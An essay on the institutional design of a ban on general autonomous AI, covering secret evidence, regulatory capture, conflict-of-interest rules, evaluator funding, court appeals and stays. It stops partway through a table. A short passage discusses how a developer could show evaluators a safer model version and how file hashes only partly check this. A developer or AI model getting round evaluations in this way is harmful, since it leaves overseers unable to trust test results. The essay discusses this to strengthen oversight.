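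Britain has used security-cleared "special advocates" since 1997, at first in immigration cases involving national security. The advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person the court has excluded, but after seeing it generally needs permission to discuss the case with that person. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that suspects under control orders must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. A special advocate could similarly represent the public, or countries without a vote, when a certifier considers ending an AI ban. The advocate would need help from security-cleared engineers, because a lawyer alone might not notice a weak test. Outside experts would also need to know roughly what the evidence was about to suggest questions for the advocate to ask.

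In nuclear licensing, a company that wants the NRC to withhold a document containing commercial secrets must justify this in a sworn statement. The NRC can publish a trade secret anyway if the public's right to understand the decision outweighs the harm to the company. Groups that contest a licence can ask to see protected documents under a non-disclosure agreement, and documents about a plant's security also require a background check. Such agreements would work less well for AI, because a researcher who has seen a better training method cannot forget it, whereas an engineer who has studied a rival's valve can avoid copying it. Most people qualified to assess the training method also work for a developer or may do so later.

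The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets during inspections. If one member country demands a "challenge inspection" of a site in another, the host can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. It must still make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden does not break the treaty. Inspectors can therefore check for a banned chemical without learning a company's recipe. But this requires a list of what to look for, which inspectors of AI systems would lack.

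Finally, evaluators can run their tests at a secure site and take away only the results. This protects the model from theft, but if the developer owns the site, it also controls the machines and could show the evaluators a safer version. To guard against this, the evaluators could record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. An inspector could later use the hash to check that the developer was using the same files, but not that the developer's logs are complete or that the model has the same tools and instructions as in the test.

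### When a treaty body may disclose a secret

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspecting organisation can release information about a member state with that state's consent. Without consent, it can release confidential information only through strict procedures tied to the needs of the treaty. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues is broader and lets its technical body share details if doing so may reduce the risk of human extinction.

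The advantage is that a government or company might not be able to hide a danger by calling it confidential. But "may" sets a very low bar, because nearly any detail about how a system fails might help somebody make AI safer, even if it might also help somebody else build a more dangerous system. A better rule would require the body to consider first whether telling only a few people would bring most of the benefit, and then to compare the two effects. The United States or China could presumably also use its veto to block a disclosure that embarrassed it.

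### A minimum public record: a synthesis

No existing law or proposal contains the following list, which combines lessons from these cases. Before a decision to lift the ban takes effect, the certifier should publish:

1. the systems that the decision would allow, and a finding on each exit criterion, with a range for the remaining risk
2. a list of all the evidence it used, including a general description of each withheld item, the reason for withholding it and the name of the official who agreed
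3. a statement of whether it would have reached the same finding without the withheld items
4. the names of the reviewers who saw those items, and any requests that the developer refused or checks that it stopped
5. the vote, with the majority and the minority each giving their own reasons
6. a date for reconsidering each redaction.

If the finding that the ban may end depends on withheld evidence, a second team that the developer did not choose should examine that evidence before the ban ends. Evidence that nobody outside the developer has examined should not count in favour of lifting the ban.

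Secret evidence of danger needs a different rule, because ignoring it could be disastrous. Such evidence should be enough to postpone the decision for a fixed period, perhaps six months, while cleared reviewers examine it. Without a time limit, a government that wanted to keep the ban could prolong it indefinitely by citing intelligence that it never had to show anyone.

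## Conflicts of interest and capture of the certifier

When part of the evidence is secret, the public has to trust the people who have seen it, many of whom may gain or lose from the decision. A certifier could also be captured, meaning that its decisions come to favour the interests of a group it regulates or depends on. This could be a group that wants the ban to end early or one that benefits while it lasts.

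### Who would gain from lifting or keeping the ban

Developers of general autonomous AI have the most obvious motive to influence the certifier, because they could sell these systems once the ban ended. The leading developer might want exit criteria that match its own safety methods, while a company two years behind might prefer the ban to last until it caught up.

A company that sells tool AI, such as software that only reads X-rays, would gain if general systems that could replace its product stayed illegal. But many small companies build their tools on larger companies' general models, so a ban that stopped those models from improving could also hurt them. Today's leading developers might gain the most. They could keep selling their most capable models, which would still count as tool AI if they lacked autonomy, while the ban protected them from rivals with something better. A company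 could also switch between supporting and opposing the ban from one year to the next.

Safety researchers and evaluators could come to depend on the ban for grants and jobs, and the certifying agency could come to depend on it for its budget and purpose. A researcher who has predicted disaster for ten years also has a reputation to protect. But many safety researchers work for AI developers and own shares in them, which gives them a reason to want the ban lifted. Evaluators might even get more work after the ban if a licensing system replaced it.

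### How a motive turns into influence

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that companies often seek regulation. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* summarises his paper, which describes the state's power as a "potential resource or threat to every industry". A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth billions to a few companies and cost each consumer only a few dollars, so only the companies organise. This could explain why tool-AI companies might defend a ban. It applies equally to developers who want the ban to end, since they are also a small group and the risk would be spread across many people.

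In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how a regulation can gain both moral and commercial support. Baptists wanted bars closed by law on Sundays because they opposed drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same law because it closed their competitors. Safety campaigners could similarly make the public argument for an AI ban while tool-AI companies supplied the money. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that campaigners can shape how lawmakers understand a new technology, which gives industry lobbyists a chance to distort the resulting rules. A coalition for lifting the ban could also combine moral and commercial support, with patients who need new cures making the moral argument. Commercial support does not prove the moral argument wrong in either case.

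Yandle also thought that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules because these are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. A single limit on training computation is such a rule, so an agency might keep it even after someone had developed a better test.

*The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) explains why rules that raise some companies' profits are hard to end. Suppose a ban on general AI raises a tool-AI company's profits by $1 billion a year and investors expect this to last forever. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the extra profits add $20 billion to the company's share value. The original owners get that gain. If they sell, the new owners pay the higher price and earn only a normal return. But together the new owners would lose $20 billion if the ban ended, so they would fight to keep it even though it never made them rich.

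Credible exit criteria would make the trap smaller. If investors thought the ban had a 10 percent chance of ending each year, the same profits would add only about $6 billion to the share price. If the ban were relaxed, the trap would work in the other direction, because investors in newly legal systems would lose heavily if the ban came back.

A regulator can also be influenced by those it relies on for information and staff. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. Regulators also struggle to match private pay, according to von Knebel, a policy fellow at the Mila research institute. The certifier might therefore hire mainly from safety organisations, and these recruits would probably bring those organisations' assumptions with them, even if nobody offered them a bribe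 or a future job.

### What counts as proof of capture

People allege capture much more often than they prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that many scholars infer it from a suggestive quotation or a correlation. Scholars often quote an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission could be made useful to the railways. Olney had an interest in the matter, and his prediction does not show that the commission later favoured the railways.

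Their own definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, sets a higher standard. Somebody who alleges capture has to establish that:

- regulation has repeatedly moved away from the public interest
- it has moved towards the interests of the regulated industry
- this happened "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

Anyone who alleges capture also needs an idea of what the public interest is and what the regulator would otherwise have done, as Engstrom (2013) stresses. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the wording of a statute can serve as the standard. This is another reason to write specific exit criteria for an AI ban. If the law requires ten named tests and the certifier ends the ban after seven, it has clearly departed from the law.

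A decision that benefits an industry does not by itself prove capture. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers blamed existing stations that wanted less competition. Moss and Carpenter report in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book, that a closer study found no sign of improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the refusal.

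Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, used data on 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents to argue that groups are more likely to call a process captured when they did not get what they wanted. After any decision on an AI ban, the losing side would probably say that the winners had captured the certifier.

Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, which makes a regulation less useful, from strong capture, which makes it worse than no regulation. Capture is strong roughly when the loss it causes is greater than the net benefit the regulation would otherwise have. They suspect that strong capture is rare, and weak capture is a reason to repair an agency rather than abolish it.

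This definition of capture is hard to apply to an AI ban because it requires a repeated pattern, and a certifier might end the ban only once. By the time anyone could prove capture, the damage might be permanent, so drafters should guard against conflicts of interest on much weaker evidence than they would need to accuse somebody of it. The definition also covers only influence by the regulated industry, so it excludes an agency that keeps a ban to protect its own budget. Researchers who use such definitions will mainly find bias caused by industry influence.

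### Evidence about AI companies

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They asked how industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI, and counted how many of the 17 interviews each method came up in.

| Method of influence | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by steering debate away from some problems | 15 |
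| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Control over what information policymakers get | 9 |
| The high status of industry figures | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about its influence. Their main worry was that regulation would be too weak or would never come. Companies' use of AI policy to hold back competitors came up in only three interviews, and one expert said that building regulatory barriers made little sense when a training run already cost a billion dollars.

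The study therefore gives more support to the fear that a ban will be lifted early than to the fear that tool-AI companies will defend it. But in 2024 there was no ban for those companies to defend. The sample was also small, included nobody from a company developing general-purpose AI, and is now nearly three years old. Wei and colleagues also cite a count in which industry organisations had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, but this does not show whether the lobbying succeeded.

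*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) goes further and accuses governments of complicity. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* lists some of the paper's examples: former policymakers who took jobs with AI companies, large political donations, and public officials who owned shares in companies they regulated. Such ties give officials a motive to favour the industry, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard, a claim of capture must also show that the ties changed a decision.

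### Do drug regulators err towards delay?

The best evidence on needless caution comes from medicine. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction* argues that when the agency approves a harmful drug, the victims are identifiable and the mistake comes to light, but when it withholds a good drug, hardly anybody knows who would have lived. An opinion article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that manufacturers rarely protest about delays for fear of antagonising the agency. Officials can therefore protect their careers by withholding approval.

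An AI certifier might feel the same pressure to be cautious, since nobody can identify the patients whom a delayed system would have cured. But losing the job is the worst career penalty an official faces, however large the disaster. Career incentives could therefore make a certifier too cautious about ordinary accidents and still not cautious enough about extinction.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) tried to calculate how cautious the agency should be. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that does not work. Montazerhodjat and Lo compared the harm of rejecting a good drug, which depends on how severe the disease is, with the harm of a useless drug's side effects. They scored pancreatic cancer at 0.71 and side effects at 0.07, and calculated that trials for that disease should allow a 27.9 percent chance.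 For prostate cancer, which scored only 0.05, the figure was 1.2 percent.

The usual threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and too lax for the other five, which included diabetes and breast cancer. A later version of the study, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gave thresholds of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

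These results depend on debatable assumptions. The 2015 calculation assumes that every drug has an even chance of working before its trial, and it uses one figure for the side effects of all drugs. If only one drug in ten worked and the trials stayed the same size, the formula would give a threshold of about 9 percent for pancreatic cancer, and 2.5 percent would be too strict for only about seven of the 25 diseases. An even chance is reasonable for late-stage drug trials, roughly half of which succeed. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for a new kind of AI, but regulators can at least state their assumptions openly. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the FDA is moving towards Bayesian methods for drug trials, which combine new data with an explicit starting estimate.

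The calculation also treats the supply of drugs as fixed, whereas Tetenov (2017) assumes that companies run expensive trials because they expect to profit from approval. Suppose a trial costs $100 million and approval is worth $2 billion. At a threshold of 2.5 percent, a company with a useless drug can expect a return of $50 million, which is less than the trial costs, so it has no reason to run one. At 27.8 percent the expected return is $556 million, so many more useless drugs would enter trials. The end of an AI ban could be worth so much to a developer that even a 1 percent chance of fooling the certifier would justify the cost of applying. The certifier should therefore not treat an application as a sign that the developer believes its system is safe.

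Other critics think drug regulation is too lax. Respectful Insolence's *What if, rather than being too stringent about drug approval* (2017) describes a *Nature* article by two bioethicists who argued that regulators accept too little evidence from research done before human trials. The FDA also has a financial reason to please manufacturers, because their fees pay for about two thirds of its work on human drugs.

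The evidence supports the claim that one threshold for every disease will be too strict for some and too lax for others, but not the broader claim that the FDA generally delays too much. The 2.5 percent threshold is a statistical convention that researchers adopted long ago, so a poor choice of threshold is not evidence that the agency is self-interested.

### Independence rules at four bodies

The European Union's AI Act creates a scientific panel of up to 60 experts that can warn the Commission's AI Office about dangerous general-purpose models. The panel's rules on independence differ considerably from those of the UN's AI panel, the IPCC and the FDA's advisory committees.

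| Body | Who appoints members | Who learns of their interests | What can exclude them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | The public | Ties that compromise independence from any AI provider |
| UN AI panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The UN, to which members must disclose conflicts | Employment by the UN, but not by an AI company |
| IPCC | Scientists on its bureau choose authors from nominees | The IPCC, in confidence | A current interest that could seriously impair objectivity |
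| FDA advisory committees | The FDA | The FDA, which publishes any waivers | A financial interest that the decision could affect |

The EU rule covers providers of any AI system, so it applies to experts with ties to tool-AI companies as well as to those with ties to developers of general AI. A rule that named only the developers under the ban would miss commercial pressure from tool-AI companies. Under the IPCC's policy, an expert who holds a strong opinion but has nothing to gain from it has no conflict of interest. An AI certifier would need to make the same distinction between opinion and interest, because it could otherwise exclude nearly everybody who has thought hard about the danger.

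Both the IPCC and the FDA allow exceptions to their conflict-of-interest rules. The IPCC can keep an author with a conflict if the author's contribution is unique and the conflict can be managed. The FDA can grant a waiver when its need for an expert's services outweighs the risk from the conflict, though its guidance generally excludes anyone whose relevant financial interests exceed $50,000. Its committees have also included industry representatives who may speak but not vote. In 2025 the agency said it would remove company employees from these seats where the law allowed.

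None of the four bodies generally forbids its members to work for an affected company after their service. In 2018 the journal *Science* studied 107 doctors who had voted on FDA committees and found that 40 later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of the drugs they had voted on or from competitors. A member who expects a later job or payment has a reason not to offend the industry, and a disclosure form cannot record an offer that nobody has made yet. The payments *Science* found do not prove that anyone voted for a reward, since companies also want to hire the leading specialists.

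### Too few experts without ties

Strict conflict-of-interest rules make it hard to find qualified certifiers when few people understand the subject. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that the large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point received money from big technology companies or worked for them. This figure counts a small grant long ago the same as a current salary, but a rule against all past ties would exclude most of the field.

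Suppose 300 people worldwide could judge whether a method for controlling general autonomous AI works. If three quarters had disqualifying ties and one in five of the rest agreed to serve, the certifier would have 15 experts, enough for one panel but not for a second team to check its work. Many of the 15 might also depend on grants from foundations that support AI safety, so a rule that barred only company ties could bias the panel towards keeping the ban.

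Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study of FDA committee votes found that members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval tended to favour its drug, while members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. This is a reason to tolerate experts who have worked for several drug companies. That reason is weaker for a decision to end an AI ban, because competing developers would all benefit.

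A sensible compromise would bar current employees, shareholders and grant recipients of affected companies from voting, but let them give evidence and answer questions. People with older ties could vote if they disclosed those ties publicly. Members would agree not to work for any affected company for, say, two years after the decision. AI companies pay so well that this could cost an expert millions of dollars, so the certifier would have to pay generously to recruit experts.

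### Who pays the evaluators

Taxpayers fund government AI evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute. METR relies on donations and has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free use of their models. OpenAI said in 2025 that it paid some outside testers, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and that payment never depended on the results.

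An evaluator that accepts no fee from the developer still relies on it for access, and may not be invited back after a harsh report. Wei and colleagues count such pressure on private auditors as a form of capture, and give the example of a company that becomes so close to its auditors that the audits stop working.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid can affect what they report. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how researchers and the state regulator randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories reduced pollution.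 The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much the payment alone contributed. AI evaluations also have no equivalent of a pollution reading that a second inspector can take again.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers under government supervision, and that certified developers receive some protection from lawsuits. It argues that a central regulator could fall under the influence of AI companies, or of professions that AI threatens, such as law and teaching. Pressure from these professions would be a danger under a ban too, since workers who feared for their jobs would have good reason to oppose lifting it. But if developers could choose among several private certifiers, they might pick the most lenient, as the Gujarat factories presumably did.

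AVERI, a non-profit institute that the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest resembles today's outside testing with limited access, and the highest would be reliable enough to support an international treaty. A certifier would need something close to the highest level. The certifier should also assign the evaluators itself and pay them from a levy on all AI companies. The evaluators should have a legal right of access that no developer could withdraw after a bad report.

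### Which rules work against which pressure

Most existing conflict rules concern company money, so they protect better against early lifting than against needless retention.

| Rule | Against early lifting | Against needless retention |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose and sell shares in AI companies | Helps | Helps if it includes tool-AI companies |
| Disclose grants and campaign roles | Helps a little | Helps |
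| Wait before working for a developer | Helps | No effect |
| Assign evaluators and pay them from a levy | Helps | Helps if their income does not depend on the ban |
| Guarantee the agency other work after the ban | No effect | Helps |
| Publish the estimated cost of waiting | No effect, and may add pressure to lift | Helps |

If the law guaranteed the certifier's staff a role in supervising AI after the ban, with the same budget for at least five years, they would have much less reason to prolong the ban. The guarantee should not be so generous that the agency would gain by ending the ban.

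These rules do little about shared beliefs or dependence on developers for information. Some remedies in Moss and Carpenter's book are more useful, such as training the agency's own specialists, recruiting people from varied backgrounds and appointing internal "devil's advocates". Dividing the work among several agencies is a common defence against collusion, but for AI it could leave each agency with too few experts to question what developers tell it.

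The book also includes a proposal to have the White House office that reviews new federal regulations review agencies' failures to act as well. A similar office could examine an AI certifier every two years and ask why it had not ended the ban. The reviewers would need to come from outside the AI field, and the certifier should be free to answer that the evidence is still too weak.

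## Appeals and court review

Anyone who thinks a certifier was careless or captured will want somebody else to check its decision. Most courts would consider only whether the certifier obeyed the law and explained its decision. A specialist appeals body could reassess the science from the beginning. The law that creates the ban must also settle who may appeal and whether the ban stays in force until the appeal is over.

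### Who may sue

A challenge can fail before any judge looks at the evidence. In September 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. Texas had objected in written comments, and Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in the region, had asked to join the licensing proceeding. The commission refused Fasken's request because the company had not shown a genuine dispute on an important point, and a court upheld the refusal.

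In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that neither objector could challenge the licence. The law on appeals from the commission allows only an aggrieved "party" to sue, and only within 60 days. A party is the applicant or someone the commission has admitted to the proceeding, and sending comments is not enough to become one. The Court therefore did not decide whether the commission had the power to license such a site.

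The general US statute on agency decisions lets an aggrieved "person" sue, whereas the nuclear rule lets only a "party" to the agency's proceeding do so. If an AI ban copied the nuclear rule, a developer that applied for permission would automatically be a party and could contest a refusal, but people who feared its system would first have to persuade the certifier to admit them. It would therefore be easier to challenge keeping the ban too long than lifting it too early.

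Federal courts hear only concrete disputes, so challengers normally have to show how a decision would harm them in particular. This is difficult when everyone shares the danger. Insurers may be able to show it more easily than campaigners, because they would have to pay for accidents. The law could also admit as parties every state government and the team that opposed lifting the ban at the certifier's hearing, though a court might still require that team to show how the decision would harm it.

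The outcome of an appeal can also depend on which court hears it. An appeals court in Washington held in 2004 that the commission could license private storage sites, but the appeals court for Texas disagreed and cancelled the licence in 2023. Every appeal under an AI ban should go to the same court, so that challengers cannot choose the court most likely to agree with them.

### Reasons for ending a safety rule

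The leading American case on ending a safety rule is about seatbelts. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

NHTSA cancelled the requirement in 1981, under a new president, before it took effect. The agency had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives.

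Insurance companies successfully sued the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for ending a car safety rule. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), all nine justices of the Supreme Court found the agency's explanation inadequate because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court rejected the carmakers' argument that ending a rule deserves no more scrutiny than declining to make one. It held that an agency that changes course must give a reasoned analysis, and that any presumption is "against changes in current policy that are not justified by the rulemaking record". A certifier would therefore have to explain more to end an AI ban than to leave it in place.

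Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, thought that a change of political philosophy after an election could justify a fresh look at a rule's costs and benefits. The majority did not adopt this view, as McKarcher (2008) notes in *Restoring Reason*. The Court softened its position a little in 2009. An agency no longer has to show that its new policy is better than the old one, but it must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact. A certifier that had reported a serious danger two years earlier would owe this fuller explanation if it now found that the danger had passed.

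These duties bind agencies but not legislatures. A court could not have struck down Wisconsin's repeal of its mining law merely because the legislators had too little evidence.

### Predictions at the frontier of science

Judges are much less demanding about scientific predictions. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would never leak once sealed in a permanent underground site, although no such site existed. The commission admitted that water might get in, and it called the evidence that it would find a suitable place "tentative but favorable". An appeals court ruled the assumption arbitrary because it kept the uncertainty from affecting any decision on a power plant.

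The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this ruling in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), 18 days before the seatbelt ruling. The commission had disclosed the uncertainties, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and balanced it with a pessimistic assumption that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the site was closed. The Court wrote that judges must generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science, and that the basic choice about nuclear power belongs to legislators and the public.

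The United States still has no permanent site, so nobody knows whether the prediction was right. A finding that a new AI system will stay under human control would also be a prediction at the frontier of science. If the certifier published its evidence, listed its doubts and explained its conclusion, a court would probably uphold the decision whichever way it went. Such appeals can catch a careless decision but offer little protection against a careful one that is wrong. Courts might defer less to the certifier than they did to the nuclear commission if it had left no margin for error elsewhere in its analysis.

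### Who interprets the exit criteria

American judges would now decide for themselves what the exit criteria mean. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) explains that courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, under a doctrine called *Chevron*. That changed in a dispute over whether a federal agency could make herring boats pay up to $710 a day for observers on board, which the fisheries law did not clearly address.

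The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, courts must now use their own judgement about whether an agency has stayed within its authority, and may not defer to it merely because the statute is ambiguous. The Court pointed to an older tradition in which judges often accepted an agency's findings of fact if evidence supported them, but not its view of the law.

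If an AI ban could end once there was a "broad scientific consensus", a court would decide whether that phrase means 60 percent of researchers or 90 percent, and the certifier would find out how many agree. A judge could also reject the new department's reading of the loose definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill, so the department would have less freedom than the definition suggests. Drafters can let experts settle a term's meaning by saying so in the statute, but this would give the certifier more power over its own test.

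| Question on appeal | How closely a US federal court looks |
|---|---|
| What do the exit criteria mean? | It decides for itself |
| Did the certifier follow the required procedure? | Closely, but it generally cannot add steps that the law omits |
| Did the certifier explain its decision? | Fairly closely, especially after a change of course |
| Is the scientific prediction right? | Lightly, if the certifier disclosed the uncertainties |
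| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Not at all, unless the law sets a limit |

Because courts generally cannot add procedures, anyone who wants an adversarial hearing before the ban ends has to write it into the law.

### A court that delayed a relaxation

Judges have delayed the relaxation of a restriction on new technology before. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA at first banned releasing engineered organisms into the open air, but a 1978 amendment let NIH approve exceptions. NIH then approved an outdoor experiment with altered bacteria by University of California scientists, which would have been the first deliberate release of its kind.

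Three environmental groups and two individuals sued in September 1983 under a law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions. The trial court criticised the 1978 amendment for resting on too little discussion of releases, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*. In May 1984 the court blocked the experiment and barred NIH from approving any others.

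In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit kept the block on an experiment that would release bacteria until NIH completed a proper assessment, but it lifted the wider bar as too broad. The court ruled against the experiment because NIH had not examined the risks carefully enough, not because it found the bacteria dangerous. Its opinion quotes a congressional report that described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk".

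An agency that carried out the required review could win in court. In 1986 a court upheld an Environmental Protection Agency permit for testing altered bacteria (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, Environmental Law Reporter). The first approved field test began in 1987, nearly four years after the original lawsuit. The courts caused only part of that delay, since one California county had imposed its own moratorium and forced a test to move.

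### Overruling the scientists in Europe

European judges have reviewed a ban imposed by a government that was more cautious than its experts. In 1998 the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. The EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to public health, and Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the ban in court.

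Pfizer argued that the EU had assessed the risk badly, misapplied the precautionary principle and failed to give proper reasons. According to UNEP's summary, the court rejected all these claims. It dismissed the case in September 2002 (Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002). The court held that a ban cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk, but that governments need not wait for proof of harm. It also held that governments may depart from their experts' advice, because experts do not answer to voters. Governments that do so must give reasons of at least the same scientific level as the advice.

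The same standard would suit governments that reject a scientific panel's finding on an AI ban, whether they want to keep or lift the ban.

None of these courts redid the science. The European Chemicals Agency's Board of Appeal can, because it has technical as well as legal members and may take a new decision itself. A similar board for AI might notice a mistake that a court would let through. But it would need its own experts and separate evidence, or it might repeat the certifier's error. The board should be able to send a decision back but not to lift the ban itself, since developers would otherwise get a second chance to end the ban after every refusal.

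### Treaties without an independent judge

Most treaty bodies offer no appeal against their decisions. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a dispute procedure, but it works poorly for this purpose:

1. A state that suspects a violation notifies the other state, the Director-General and the Executive Council.
2. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
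3. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council to rule. The Council may order more documents or hold closed technical sessions.
4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions.

The procedure sets no deadline for the Council's own ruling. If Brazil complained that the United States and China had raised the training limit too far, those two governments, as the Council's first members, would judge the complaint.

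Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply. That convention also encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, a step the draft leaves out. The Council's recommendations could go to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China have vetoes there as well.

The short deadlines make sense for disputes over a secret training run. The draft lets states use sabotage or even military force as a last resort against a project to build superintelligence, and its drafters hope that states will wait for a ruling first. A state that does not expect a fair ruling has less reason to wait. Lifting the ban is not an emergency, so an appeal against a decision to lift it could take months.

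The law of the sea offers a better model. The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, and member states can challenge it before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of 11 judges from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Mining contractors can bring some cases too. The chamber can rule that the authority broke the treaty, exceeded its powers or misused them, but may not replace the authority's discretion with its own. It can also order temporary measures while a case is pending.

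A chamber like this would give the states outside the Council an independent judge without letting lawyers decide whether an AI system is safe. However, the United States and China might refuse to accept one. The United States, for example, has never joined the law of the sea convention.

### Keeping the ban in force during an appeal

An appeal can correct a wrongful refusal to end the ban, but if the certifier wrongly ends the ban, developers may build a dangerous system before a court rules. A developer's appeal against a refusal should therefore leave the ban in place, and a successful appeal should send the decision back to the certifier with a deadline.

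An appeal against lifting the ban needs a stay, which suspends the decision until the case is over. Courts do not usually grant one automatically. The seatbelt case shows the danger of not having one, since carmakers never had to comply during the litigation even though they lost in both courts. The insurers won in the appeals court in 1982, and the court set September 1983 as the new compliance date. NHTSA replied that carmakers could not be ready before September 1985, and the appeals court withdrew its order once the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case.

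An automatic stay would suspend a decision as soon as somebody appealed it. The European Chemicals Agency has one, but many of its appeals come from companies it has ordered to test a substance, so the stay can delay safety data. For AI, the stay should cover only decisions that loosen the ban, so that a decision to restore the ban takes effect at once.

The main objection to an automatic stay is that opponents could use lawsuits to prolong the ban. A tool-AI company that profited from the ban might pay for them. In the Texas case, the Supreme Court ruled three years and nine months after the commission granted the licence, and found that the objectors had no right to sue. An automatic stay until the final judgement would have let them block the project for all that time.

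A rough calculation gives a limit on how long a stay should last. Suppose the certifier is 99 percent sure that the systems are safe, and an appeal would catch one wrong decision in five. A stay then has a 0.2 percent chance of preventing a premature end to the ban and a 99 percent chance of needlessly delaying safe systems. If the certifier votes every two years, a needless refusal delays safe systems by two years. If ending the ban prematurely is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, it is as bad as 198 years of needless delay. The stay is then worthwhile if it lasts less than 0.002 × 198 / 0.99 years, or just under five months. Someone who considers a premature end to the ban even worse would accept a longer stay.

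The law could therefore limit the automatic stay in several ways:

- It ends after 90 days unless the court extends it.
- All challengers must file within 30 days of the decision, and later lawsuits do not start a new stay. The decision takes effect only after those 30 days.
- Challengers can rely only on objections that somebody raised at the certifier's hearing, unless they have new evidence.
- It covers only the systems that the appeal concerns, just as the appeals court in the bacteria case blocked one experiment and let NIH consider others.

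Courts sometimes make challengers deposit money to cover the losses that a delay causes. A deposit would discourage frivolous appeals, but a three-month delay could cost a leading developer billions of dollars, so only a rich competitor could afford to challenge. It would be fairer to make challengers pay the other side's legal costs if their case is hopeless.

When deciding whether to grant or extend a stay, American courts usually consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and how a stay would affect other people and the public. Because judges defer to agencies on scientific predictions, a challenger with good evidence of danger might still be unlikely to win. The law should let the court extend the stay once if the challenger raises a serious question about the certifier's reasoning and the harm could be permanent.

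## When one state declares the conditions met

A court or certifier can delay the end of the ban only in countries that accept its authority. A government that thinks the exit criteria have been met, or that finds it useful to say so, could act alone in four ways.

| Move | What the state must show | Does the ban still bind it? |
|---|---|---|
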